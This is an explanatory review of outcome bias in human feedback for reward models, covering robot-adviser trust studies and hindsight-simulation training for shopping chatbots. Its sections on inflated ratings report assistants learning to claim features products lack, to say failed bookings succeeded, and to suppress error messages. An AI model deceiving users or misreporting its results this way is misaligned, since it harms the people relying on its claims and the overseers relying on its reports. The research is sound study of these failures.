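# Outcome bias in human feedback for reward models: crediting the AI for results of the user's own choices

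## How human ratings train a reward model, and what outcome bias is

Companies train AI assistants partly on human ratings. People rate a large number of responses, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then adjusts the assistant until its responses score well with the reward model. Outcome bias is a long-documented error in which people think better of a decision when it turns out well, even if luck made the difference. When people rate an assistant's advice after seeing how it turned out, the same error can enter the training data.

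Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, describe two equally able and motivated graduate students writing literature reviews for a course. Both get the same recommendations for papers from an AI agent that is sometimes wrong. By chance, one student follows the good recommendations and ignores the bad ones, while the other chooses badly and gets a lower grade. Their ratings of the agent ought to match because it gave them the same advice, but the student with the better grade will plausibly rate it more favorably. Gurney and colleagues found a correlation of this kind in data from two experiments with a simulated robot adviser.

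Suppose the agent's developer trains on those two ratings. The same advice is rated good in one record and poor in the other because of what the students did. This difference might average out as noise, or it might change what the agent learns to do. Gurney and colleagues measured ratings but did not train a model on them, so we have to infer the answer from how training works.

### From a label to a trained assistant

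The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already answer questions and has three steps.

1. The developer collects labels. A label is one recorded judgement by a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Most often the rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score.
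3. The developer optimises the assistant against the reward model. The assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

(The textbook account by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the initial instruction training as a step and runs the first two steps above together. The parts are the same.)

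RLHF once made up nearly all of a model's training after the initial training on text, but it is now one of several stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. RLHF is used for what is hard to specify, including much advice, since no program can check whether a student should have read a particular paper. Developers still pay people for this feedback. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks.

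The reward model approximates what people want, and the third step trains the assistant to produce responses that it scores highly. Biases that raters share can therefore end up in the assistant. Lambert gives several known examples, including preferences for long answers and for agreement with the user's opinions. Those biases concern the text of the response. Outcome bias would be a more unusual example, because an outcome lies outside the text.

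### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that a rater's choice is a noisy reading of the two strengths. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

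P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Say the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The developer fits the model by comparing these probabilities with the raters' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training lowers the average penalty across all labels. If raters picked A in 73 of every 100 such comparisons, a score difference of about 1 would fit best, and training would not change it.

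The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the prediction. Each score depends only on the prompt and the response, so a student's grade is not an input unless somebody typed it into the conversation. If the two students had word-for-word the same exchange with the agent, a reward model must give both exchanges the same score, however far apart the students' ratings were.

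### Kinds of label, and when raters give them

The formula takes a *pairwise comparison*, a label for which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The two students instead each gave a *single rating*, a label for one response or conversation on its own, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a mark from 1 to 5. In a comparison, one person in one situation judges both responses, whereas single ratings of similar responses come from different people, whose days may have gone very differently.

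According to Lambert, reward models are commonly trained on pairwise comparisons, with single ratings often kept as supplementary information. But single ratings are the easiest to collect from a product with many users, and some developers train on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love Reactions" that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a response by pressing and holding it. Each training example consists of up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user left the reaction. The model learns to estimate the probability of a 1. During training, it was used alongside two other reward models, one of them fitted to pairwise preferences from expert annotators.

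*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbot models in commercial use, reports that a model of users' thumbs-up agreed well with the team's ordinary preference reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. But it failed as a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because of when users press the button. They tended to give the thumbs-up to a later concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that came before it, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. The team kept the thumbs-up model only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

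The timing of a rating can therefore affect the label even within one chat. The larger difference is between an *immediate rating*, which people give before they know the result of the advice, and a *hindsight rating*, which they give after seeing a real or simulated outcome. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat is usually still an immediate rating, because the user has not yet handed in the essay or bought the television.

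In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of rating from the same people. Participants used a chatbot to help them shop in a mock online store for a product that met a given requirement, such as 8K resolution. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Liang and colleagues were interested in the second rating because they consider advice only as useful as its consequences. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict those consequences, and the chatbot's words may have influenced the prediction.

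Raters can give either single ratings or comparisons, whether they do so before seeing the outcome or in hindsight. The participants in the mock store gave single ratings both before and after. For training, Liang and colleagues used comparisons, with a language model acting as the rater and choosing between two chatbot services. In one condition, it chose after seeing simulated outcomes.

The term "outcome reward model" can be confusing here. In the technical literature, it means a model that learns to predict whether a solution, for instance to a mathematics problem, ends in the correct answer. "Outcome" in this term refers to the correctness of the response, not to what happens to a user later.

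### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

The standard example of outcome bias is a medical case from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants rated the quality of thinking behind the decision, from "clearly correct" to "incorrect and inexcusable".

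The physician and the reader both know the odds and the stakes, but only the reader knows how the operation went. The physician could not have used that information to decide, so the decision should get the same rating in both versions. But people rated it higher when the patient lived, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reproduced this result with a much larger sample in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

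Baron and Hershey state that a change in ratings after a good or bad result does not by itself show a bias. Outcomes are fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. If all we hear about a decision is that it ended in disaster, we can reasonably suspect it was a bad one. We can also learn about the odds from outcomes in a series of similar cases, just as we learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. Baron and Hershey called the remaining influence of outcomes a bias only after ruling out these possibilities by telling readers everything relevant.

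An *outcome effect* is any change in a rating that comes from knowing the outcome, whether or not the change is justified. *Outcome bias* is an outcome effect that is an error, because the outcome adds no information about what the rater is judging. If a user who cannot read code asks an assistant for a short program and marks the answer down when the program crashes, that outcome effect is sensible, provided the fault lay in the code. The second student marks the agent down for a grade that followed from choosing the wrong papers, which looks much more like outcome bias.

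*Hindsight bias* is a different error: the tendency to think, after an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He told people how a story ended, then asked them to estimate what odds people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were too high. In the heart case, a reader with hindsight bias would feel that the man's death had been likelier than 8%, while a reader with outcome bias can accept the 8% and still think worse of the physician because the man died. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to isolate outcome bias, and they note that the two biases can work together outside the laboratory. A hindsight rating is a rating given late. It doesn't necessarily involve either bias, and it may be better informed than an immediate rating.

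### Where an outcome comes from

Whether a rater can learn anything about an assistant from an outcome depends on how far the AI's behaviour, the user's choice, and luck each contributed to it. In the example of the two students, suppose the agent recommends ten papers, eight of them relevant. The agent is responsible for that ratio, and a worse one would have recommended four relevant papers and six irrelevant ones. Each student then chooses which of the ten to read. If the person marking the essays is tired by the second one, that is luck. Each essay's grade is a single letter that reflects all three.

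The physician in the heart case made the same decision both times, so only luck varied, whereas in the robot experiments the user's choices varied. Gurney and colleagues drew on simulations in which a robot scouted a series of buildings and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. A script fixed the sequence of correct and incorrect recommendations. Chance had little effect on what happened inside a building, because the gear always worked and entering a dangerous building without it was always fatal. Participants with the same version of the robot could therefore get different results only if they made different choices about when to follow its advice. An *own-choice outcome* is a result like this, which differs between users because they chose differently while the AI behaved the same.

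Outside a scripted experiment, the sources are harder to separate because advice mostly works through the choices of the person who receives it. In Liang and colleagues' formal model, the user's benefit is the sum of rewards over the period after the conversation ends, and each reward depends on the state of the world and what the user does. The conversation shapes the user's beliefs, which guide those actions. If the literature agent had flagged its two doubtful recommendations, the second student might have skipped them, and a result that looks like the student's own doing would have been partly the agent's. Attributing an outcome to the user's own choices requires comparing users who got the same advice, but a user filling in a rating knows only their own case.

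## The view that outcomes distort ratings: the robot advice studies

Gurney and colleagues compared many people who got the same advice, which a single user cannot do. Their paper is the most direct evidence so far that people rate an AI by the results of their own choices. The robot followed a script, so among people working with the same version, nobody had better grounds than anyone else for thinking it kind or honest. Yet in both experiments, participants who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent.

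### The task

Both experiments took place in an online simulation of a military reconnaissance mission in a foreign town. A robot scouted each building with a camera that could spot gunmen, a microphone, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then reported whether the building appeared safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to wear the protective gear.

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes the first experiment in full. A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, which the robot used to choose its reports. Putting on the gear took about 30 seconds, while a death in the simulation meant searching the town again from the start. Once inside, participants found out whether the robot had been right, even if they had ignored it.

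In this experiment, which Gurney and colleagues call Study 1, each participant completed three missions of eight buildings with one of eight versions of the robot. Half the versions were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe, and their overall accuracy was about 80%. Depending on the version, the robot gave no explanation for its reports, a confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or the readings of two or three sensors.

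Study 2 was a single mission of 45 buildings. Its three robots differed only in their explanations: one gave none, one gave reasons for its assessment, and one also described what it had learned from its errors. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) covers the same experiment and reports that the robot made five errors, two deadly and three innocuous.

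After each mission, participants filled in a trust questionnaire that Gurney and colleagues had adapted from one about employees' trust in their managers. It divides trustworthiness into three traits:

- *Ability* had 13 statements, such as "The robot is capable of performing its tasks."
- *Benevolence* had five, such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare."
- *Integrity* had three, such as "Sound principles seem to guide the robot's behavior."

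Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A participant's score for a trait is their average rating across the statements about that trait and, in Study 1, across the three missions.

### The regression and its results

For each trait in each study, Gurney and colleagues fitted this equation:

rating = b0 + bC × correct-choice rate + bF × compliance + bT × treatment + error

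The correct-choice rate is the share of buildings where the participant wore gear against a real threat or went without it in a safe building. Compliance is the share of recommendations the participant followed, and treatment is the version of the robot. The coefficient of interest, bC, estimates how much higher the rating would be if a participant went from no correct choices to all correct choices, with the same version of the robot and the same compliance.

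| Trait | Study 1: correct-choice rate | Study 1: compliance | Study 2: correct-choice rate | Study 2: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.122 | 1.889 | 3.034* | −2.884* |
| Benevolence | 3.016* | −1.024 | 4.522** | −5.211*** |
| Integrity | 1.913* | −0.254 | −0.707 | 1.130 |

(One asterisk means p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.01 and three mean p < 0.001. Study 1 has 199 participants, except for ability, where only 78 completed the scale. Study 2 has 159.)

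Benevolence is the only trait with a significant result in both studies. For integrity, the Study 1 result is significant, but the Study 2 estimate is slightly negative and not significant. Gurney and colleagues attribute this to the integrity scale, which they had cut to three statements, although the same three statements had produced a positive result in Study 1. For ability, Study 1 had too few responses to detect much. In Study 2 the coefficient is significant, but adding correct choices and compliance to a model with treatment alone did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.079), and Gurney and colleagues call this weak support.

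No real participant goes from zero correct choices to all of them, so the coefficients look larger than the effects they describe. Dividing by the number of buildings shows that each additional correct choice is associated with a benevolence rating 3.016/24 = 0.126 points higher in Study 1 and 4.522/45 = 0.100 points higher in Study 2. A participant in Study 2 with five more correct choices than the average of about 29 would rate the robot half a point higher. That's a modest difference on a seven-point scale, and the models leave about nine tenths of the variation in benevolence ratings unexplained.

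Even so, this is a problem for anyone who wants to treat ratings as a measurement of the AI. The robot was scripted, so it could not have been more concerned for one participant's welfare than another's. (For this reason, Gurney and colleagues removed a statement about the robot going out of its way to help.) If ratings of benevolence still rise with the participant's own success, the increase seems to come from the participant.

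### What differs between two equally compliant users

That argument depends on what the correct-choice rate measures once compliance is held constant. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.957 between the two measures in part of the Study 1 data, so only about 8% of the variation in either is independent of the other. The two are identical for participants whose robot never erred, so Study 1 can separate them only through participants with a faulty robot.

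The arithmetic is simplest in Study 2, where everyone faced the same 40 right and 5 wrong recommendations. With two options at each building, ignoring wrong advice always means choosing correctly. So for someone who follows *a* of the right recommendations and *b* of the wrong ones:

recommendations followed = a + b

correct choices = a + (5 − b)

A participant who followed 35 right recommendations and no wrong ones would make 40 correct choices. One who followed 30 right recommendations and all 5 wrong ones would also have followed 35, but would make only 30 correct choices. The regression predicts that the first participant would rate the robot's benevolence one point higher. This is the largest gap it can predict between participants who had the same version and followed the same number of recommendations, because only five recommendations were wrong.

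So when two participants followed the robot's advice equally often, the one with fewer correct choices had always followed more of its bad advice. The harm from bad recommendations therefore varies with the correct-choice rate. In Study 1 the link is especially direct, because the faulty robot's errors were all false reports of safety, and following one was fatal. Gurney and colleagues list the information that participants could properly use as the recommendations, whether they were correct, and "the harm created by bad recommendations". Because this list includes harm, the link is a problem for their conclusion that the correct-choice rate should make no difference to someone who uses only this information.

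A good reply is that a participant who ignored a false "safe" and wore the gear still met the gunman, and so learned just as much about the robot's camera as the participant who died. On this reply, the lower rating is still an outcome bias, and the outcome is still an own-choice outcome. But the finding is narrower than the story of the two students suggests, because people would be marking an adviser down for bad advice that they took, not for their own blunders.

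The published coefficients allow a rough check on which of these is going on. Following a right recommendation raises both compliance and the correct-choice rate, so its association with the rating is the sum of the two coefficients. Following a wrong one raises compliance and lowers the correct-choice rate, so there the correct-choice coefficient counts negatively. For benevolence in Study 2 this gives:

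each right recommendation followed: (4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.02 points

each wrong recommendation followed: (−4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.22 points

The ability ratings follow the same pattern, with differences of almost exactly zero and −0.13. This also explains the opposite signs in the Study 2 columns of the table. The two coefficients nearly cancel for good advice and reinforce each other for bad advice. Otherwise, the signs would seem to show that people disliked a robot because its advice was worth following.

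Ignoring good advice is the clearest case of a user spoiling their own result, and in Study 2 it seems to have made no difference to the ratings. Study 1 offers more support for the view that outcomes distort ratings. The same calculation for benevolence gives about +0.08 for each right recommendation followed and −0.17 for each wrong one, so participants who ignored good advice did rate the robot somewhat lower. But people who think poorly of a robot also tend to ignore it, which would produce the same pattern even if outcomes had no effect on ratings.

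These sums are point estimates, and the published tables lack the data needed to calculate error margins. The estimates also combine mild and severe consequences. Someone who ignores a correct "safe" loses half a minute putting on the gear, while someone who ignores a correct "dangerous" dies. If most of the correct advice that people ignored in Study 2 was "safe", a near-zero figure would be unsurprising even if outcomes do affect ratings.

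### Who makes more correct choices

The two students in the thought experiment differ only by chance. But real participants made their own choices, and those who chose well may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings.

Related work on compliance by Gurney and colleagues suggests that such differences last, which would not happen if people were choosing at random. Simple records of early behaviour generally predicted whether a person would follow a robot's advice better than a standard questionnaire on disposition to trust. In the 45-building experiment, people who followed the robot's first recommendation complied about 12 percentage points more often over the remaining 44 buildings than those who did not. Those who followed it immediately after its first mistake complied about 19 points more often from then on.

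Attention may have affected both participants' results and their ratings. In Study 1, a participant could tell that the camera was faulty by noticing that the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation in a supposedly safe building, or that the robot's stated confidence had dropped. Participants who read the messages more closely got more use out of the robot and could reasonably think better of it. In Wang and colleagues' data, trust in the robot's ability correlated strongly (0.71) with how well participants felt they understood its decisions.

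The explanations themselves also raise a difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that they mattered a great deal with the faulty robot and hardly at all with the perfect one. Participants whose faulty robot gave no explanation made 72% correct choices and rated its ability at 4.31. Those whose faulty robot stated its confidence made 92% correct choices and rated its ability at 6.15. To account for this, a regression needs separate terms for combinations of ability and explanation. The Study 1 models for benevolence and integrity appear to have four treatment terms, enough for ability and explanation taken singly but not for their combinations. If so, the correct-choice rate is partly standing in for whether the participant had a robot with useful explanations, which is a perfectly good reason to rate it higher. (Wang and colleagues reported this pattern for ability ratings only, so how far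 it affects the other two traits is unknown.)

Study 2 doesn't share this problem because it had no difference in ability, but participants' disposition to trust may have affected its results. Before the mission, participants answered a questionnaire on this disposition, which asks whether people in general are caring, honest and competent. Gurney and colleagues found that more trusting people complied less, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the scale, which is the opposite of what one would expect. If people who think well of others also think well of robots, this could help make compliance appear to lower benevolence ratings. The regression on ratings does not include the questionnaire, so nobody has checked whether this happened.

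Participants' opinions of the robot could also have affected their outcomes. In Study 1, they rated the robot after the first and second missions and then made more choices. A good early opinion could lead someone to pay closer attention later and so choose better. The averaged ratings mix that influence with the effect of outcomes on ratings.

### Possible causes, and the missing experiment

Gurney and colleagues suggest several psychological causes. Participants who have done badly may feel bad and judge the robot more harshly as a result, much as people in a good mood report more satisfaction with their lives. They may also look for an explanation of a poor result and find it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. Or they may reason differently after failure than after success, for instance by dwelling on what might have happened. Gurney and colleagues see a similarity to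 the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain events by someone's character when the situation is the likelier cause.

These accounts make different predictions about good advice that a user ignored. A user protecting their self-image should still blame the robot, since this is when they most need someone else to blame. A bad mood should also lower the robot's ratings whenever the result is bad enough, whoever caused it. The near-zero figure in Study 2 counts a little against both accounts, though there are doubts about how severe those results were. Gurney and colleagues say that their data cannot identify the process.

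They also acknowledge other limits. Wang and colleagues designed the original experiments to study explanations and included the trust questionnaire as a matter of routine. The analysis is correlational and covers three traits in one type of task. The authors expect the effect to appear elsewhere, but they call this an intuition and allow that the effect may be an artefact of these settings. They call for experiments designed to test the hypothesis. One proposal is to give all participants similar results, put some in a good mood and others in a bad one, and then ask them to rate the agent.

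There seems to be no published replication or randomised follow-up. The most direct test would show people identical advice, let them decide, and then assign the result at random, so that skill, attention and disposition could not explain a difference in ratings. The nearest independent evidence has the same weakness as the robot data. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that users lost more trust in an automated aid after it made an error if their own final answer was also wrong. But the task had only two possible answers, so the users who were also wrong were the ones who had followed the aid's error. Parakh and Feigh (2026) examined a different question, delayed outcomes and responsibility in a game with several AI agents.

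In a more recent experiment, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use a language model to create an image, write a message and invent acronyms. Whether the model had met participants' expectations and whether they had become more confident about working with it predicted how their impressions of it changed, but the quality of the finished work did not. Participants rated the model before being told how their work had scored, so the experiment did not test how learning an outcome affects ratings. It does show that success on a task need not improve ratings by itself, and users may have to know about the success, or at least feel it.

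### From trait ratings to training labels

Gurney and colleagues hope designers will use their finding to build agents that understand, and perhaps correct, what users believe about them. Applying the finding to training data goes beyond the paper, and the robot ratings differ from training labels in important ways.

A label usually concerns a response, whereas participants in these studies rated an adviser's character after 8 or 45 decisions, each with a visible result. The statements about ability, which cover whether the robot is capable and makes sound decisions, are closest to what a developer wants raters to judge. But the evidence on ability is thin, because one study had too few responses and another found only weak support. The findings on benevolence are more consistent, but few developers ask raters whether an assistant cares about them. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify what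 to rate, though, so a user could well press it out of general goodwill. Of the common kinds of label, a thumbs-up looks the most exposed to outcome bias, provided the user gives it after learning the outcome.

If the robot findings carry over to feedback for reward models, the clearest prediction is that users who acted on a wrong answer will rate it lower than users who ignored it. Those labels would be inconsistent, but the harsh ones would penalise an answer that deserved it. It would be more damaging for training if users gave good advice poor labels because they had failed to follow it. The two studies disagree on whether this happens. Study 1 found a small difference, which has other plausible explanations, and Study 2 found practically none.

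## The view that ratings should wait for outcomes: hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues argue for collecting ratings after people know how things turned out, the reverse of the precaution that the robot experiments suggest. An immediate rating depends on the user's forecast of the outcome, and the assistant's own words shape that forecast, so the assistant can get a good rating by making the user too hopeful. Once a user has a new television at home, for example, the assistant's description of it counts for much less, because the user can check whether it has 8K resolution.

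The argument is mainly about incentives. If rosy descriptions get good ratings, training will make the assistant's descriptions rosier. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. On this view, a low rating from a user who resents a bad result may be unfair to the assistant, but it does less damage than a rating the assistant can raise with a rosy description.

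### How an assistant can inflate an immediate rating

The argument builds on earlier work about raters who cannot see everything an AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or suppress it. A rater who finds no message has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Raters who rarely suspect concealment will prefer the log without an error message, and training on their labels will teach the agent to suppress error messages.

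Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Training on such labels favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. Where this differs from the behaviour that is best, the trained system must show at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation:* it leads raters to overestimate its results by more than the best system would, and so looks better.
- *Overjustification:* it gives up real value to stop raters underestimating it, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked.

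Liang and colleagues extend the problem from facts hidden from the rater to consequences the rater cannot foresee. A shopper can read every word of a conversation and still misjudge it, because its value depends on a later purchase. The distinction is less sharp in their store example, because the television's resolution is already fixed when the shopper asks about it. The shopper is therefore guessing at a hidden fact as much as at the future.

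The inflation can be severe. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant before and after training on immediate satisfaction, varying the information it had about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it described the product as having the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify the facts nearly as well as before. Training had weakened the link between those answers and its claims to customers.

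*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a booking assistant. The assistant's booking tool returned an error that the simulated users could not see, and the users tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it. After training on this feedback, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. A user who gave the rating at the airport would know that the booking had failed, and would be much less likely to rate the assistant well.

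The raters in all these studies were language models or mathematical stand-ins for human raters. The studies show what happens when a model is trained on ratings that can be inflated, but not how often real users give such ratings.

### From advice to label

Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A label comes about in four steps:

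1. *Advice.* A language model acting as a customer asks a store's chatbot about three products. The chatbot usually knows their features, while the customer knows at most their prices.
2. *Decision.* The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. *Outcome.* A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, generates the result, such as whether the purchased television has 8K resolution.
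4. *Label.* The customer compares this store with another one where it went through the same process, and picks the store with the more satisfactory service.

For immediate labels, the third step is left out and the customer compares the two stores on the conversations alone.

Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training labels for each of two small assistants, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the much larger Llama 3.1 70B as the customer. They trained some assistants with a reward model, the standard method, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

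In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but the assistant has no information about its resolution. The assistant trained on immediate labels told the customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on hindsight labels recommended C.

The averages follow the same pattern. With a reward model and immediate labels, the Llama 2 assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 out of 1, while its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. True utility measures how well the purchase met the customer's needs, regardless of how the customer feels about it. Hindsight labels lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight labels also gave better results for restaurant recommendations and advice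 on online courses.

These experiments do train a reward model on outcome-aware labels, but the labels come from Llama, which may not share people's tendency to blame an adviser for their own mistakes.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Both kinds of rating can be treated as estimates of the user's utility, the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t), for t from k to k + N

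The conversation ends at time k, and N is the number of later steps that count. At each step, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and r is the reward the user gets. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Now let z stand for what the user believes when the conversation ends, and write EU(s, z) for the utility to expect if the world is really in state s and the user acts on those beliefs. The two values are averages of EU over possible states of the world:

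foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model

The user's beliefs affect both the foresight and hindsight values because they determine what the user buys. In the foresight value, they also determine how good the purchase seems.

Suppose an 8K television is worth 1 to the customer and any other television is worth −1, and option B has a 30% chance of being 8K under the world model. The chatbot says that option B is 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the expected hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the foresight value closer to 1, but the expected hindsight value would stay at −0.40.

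This works only if the world model's simulation doesn't assume that the assistant's claims are true. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They argue that the assistant then has no incentive to exploit mistakes in the simulation, because nothing it writes can change them. When they replaced the large world model with the small model the assistant itself runs on, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

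The argument is incomplete because the assistant influences which product the customer buys, even though it cannot change the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator overrates one brand, an assistant that steers customers towards that brand will get better labels.

### The theorem and its rater

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead a rater needs to see. It concerns a rater who compares two conversations, A and B, after observing N steps of what followed each. The probability that the rater prefers A lies between these two values:

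σ(β(R(A) − R(B) − ε)) and σ(β(R(A) − R(B) + ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, R is the user's return (the total discounted reward), and β measures how reliably the rater picks the higher return. ε is an upper bound on the reward beyond what the rater has seen. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, ε is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. A rater who sees far enough will therefore choose almost exactly as if they had seen everything.

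The proof assumes that the rater is *Boltzmann-rational*. Such a rater judges the returns they have observed and makes only random errors, which are most common when the returns are close. This assumption settles much of the dispute about outcome bias in advance. It excludes a rater who is angrier with the assistant than the loss warrants. It also makes it correct, by definition, to prefer the conversation that ended better, even if the user's own blunder made the difference. (Preference models based on regret instead of return do not share that consequence.)

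The theorem also gives only limited support to the argument about inflated forecasts. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, in which the rater ignores what happens later, but the shopper in their story has a mistaken view of the future. The case against immediate ratings depends on the definitions of the two values and on the experiments.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama 3 assistant, one trained on immediate labels and the other on hindsight labels, with 200 online participants. Both versions were trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. The study used 10 shopping scenarios with 20 participants in each, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the assistants. Participants chose questions from a short menu and read replies the assistant had generated in advance. They rated their satisfaction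 from 1 to 5 twice, before and after those who bought a product learned whether it was suitable. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate labels | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight labels | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

(The regret rate comes from the buyers' decisions to return products.)

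At the time of the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost the same, although one left its customers much worse off. Participants' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate labels (p = 0.47), but they did for the other assistant (p = 0.0005). These results are the best evidence for waiting, because a developer who had only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more useful assistant.

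Liang and colleagues tested whether the simulated customer that supplied the training labels was a fair substitute for people. They had 30 participants evaluate each of 10 training scenarios and took the majority's choice of store. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all 10. It also matched people's actions, such as buying or leaving, with 95% accuracy.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Agreement in 10 out of 10 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and a majority vote leaves out the individual variation that real labels would contain. The description of the check also doesn't mention outcomes. The check seems to support using the model in place of people who have just finished a conversation, but it remains unclear whether the model and people respond similarly after learning of a bad outcome.

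### Anger at the chatbot or at the result?

The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is a large outcome effect, but it is not a measurement of outcome bias. A buyer who found out that the television was not 8K usually learned both that the purchase had failed and that the chatbot had told them something false. Marking the chatbot down for a false statement is reasonable, and the instructions for the simulated customer require it, since they reserve the lowest score for a chatbot that "provided misleading or incorrect information". A rater who followed those instructions would lower the score after learning the truth, even if the television had cost them nothing.

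Outcomes may still have affected the other assistant's ratings, even though the average barely changed (3.69, then 3.71). Some of its buyers regretted their purchases too, and they may have lowered their ratings while satisfied buyers raised theirs.

True utility has a similar limitation, because it measures the value of a purchase that the participant chose. A participant who misread a correct answer and bought the wrong television would lower the chatbot's score. This matters little when comparing the two assistants, because participants were assigned to them at random and careless shoppers should be about equally common in both groups. The gap of 0.59 is therefore good evidence that the assistants differed. But a training label usually concerns a single conversation, where there is no second group to cancel out the effect of the shopper's choices.

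To separate the two reactions, researchers would have to compare users who had the same conversation but chose differently. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells two customers that option B is 8K. One buys B, the other buys option C, and both later learn that B is not 8K. They now have the same evidence about the chatbot. If the customer who bought B rates the chatbot lower, the difference comes from the result or from some prior difference between the two people. The test would be sharper with an honest chatbot. If it says that B's resolution is unknown, and the customer buys B anyway and finds that it is not 8K, a lower rating is hard to defend.

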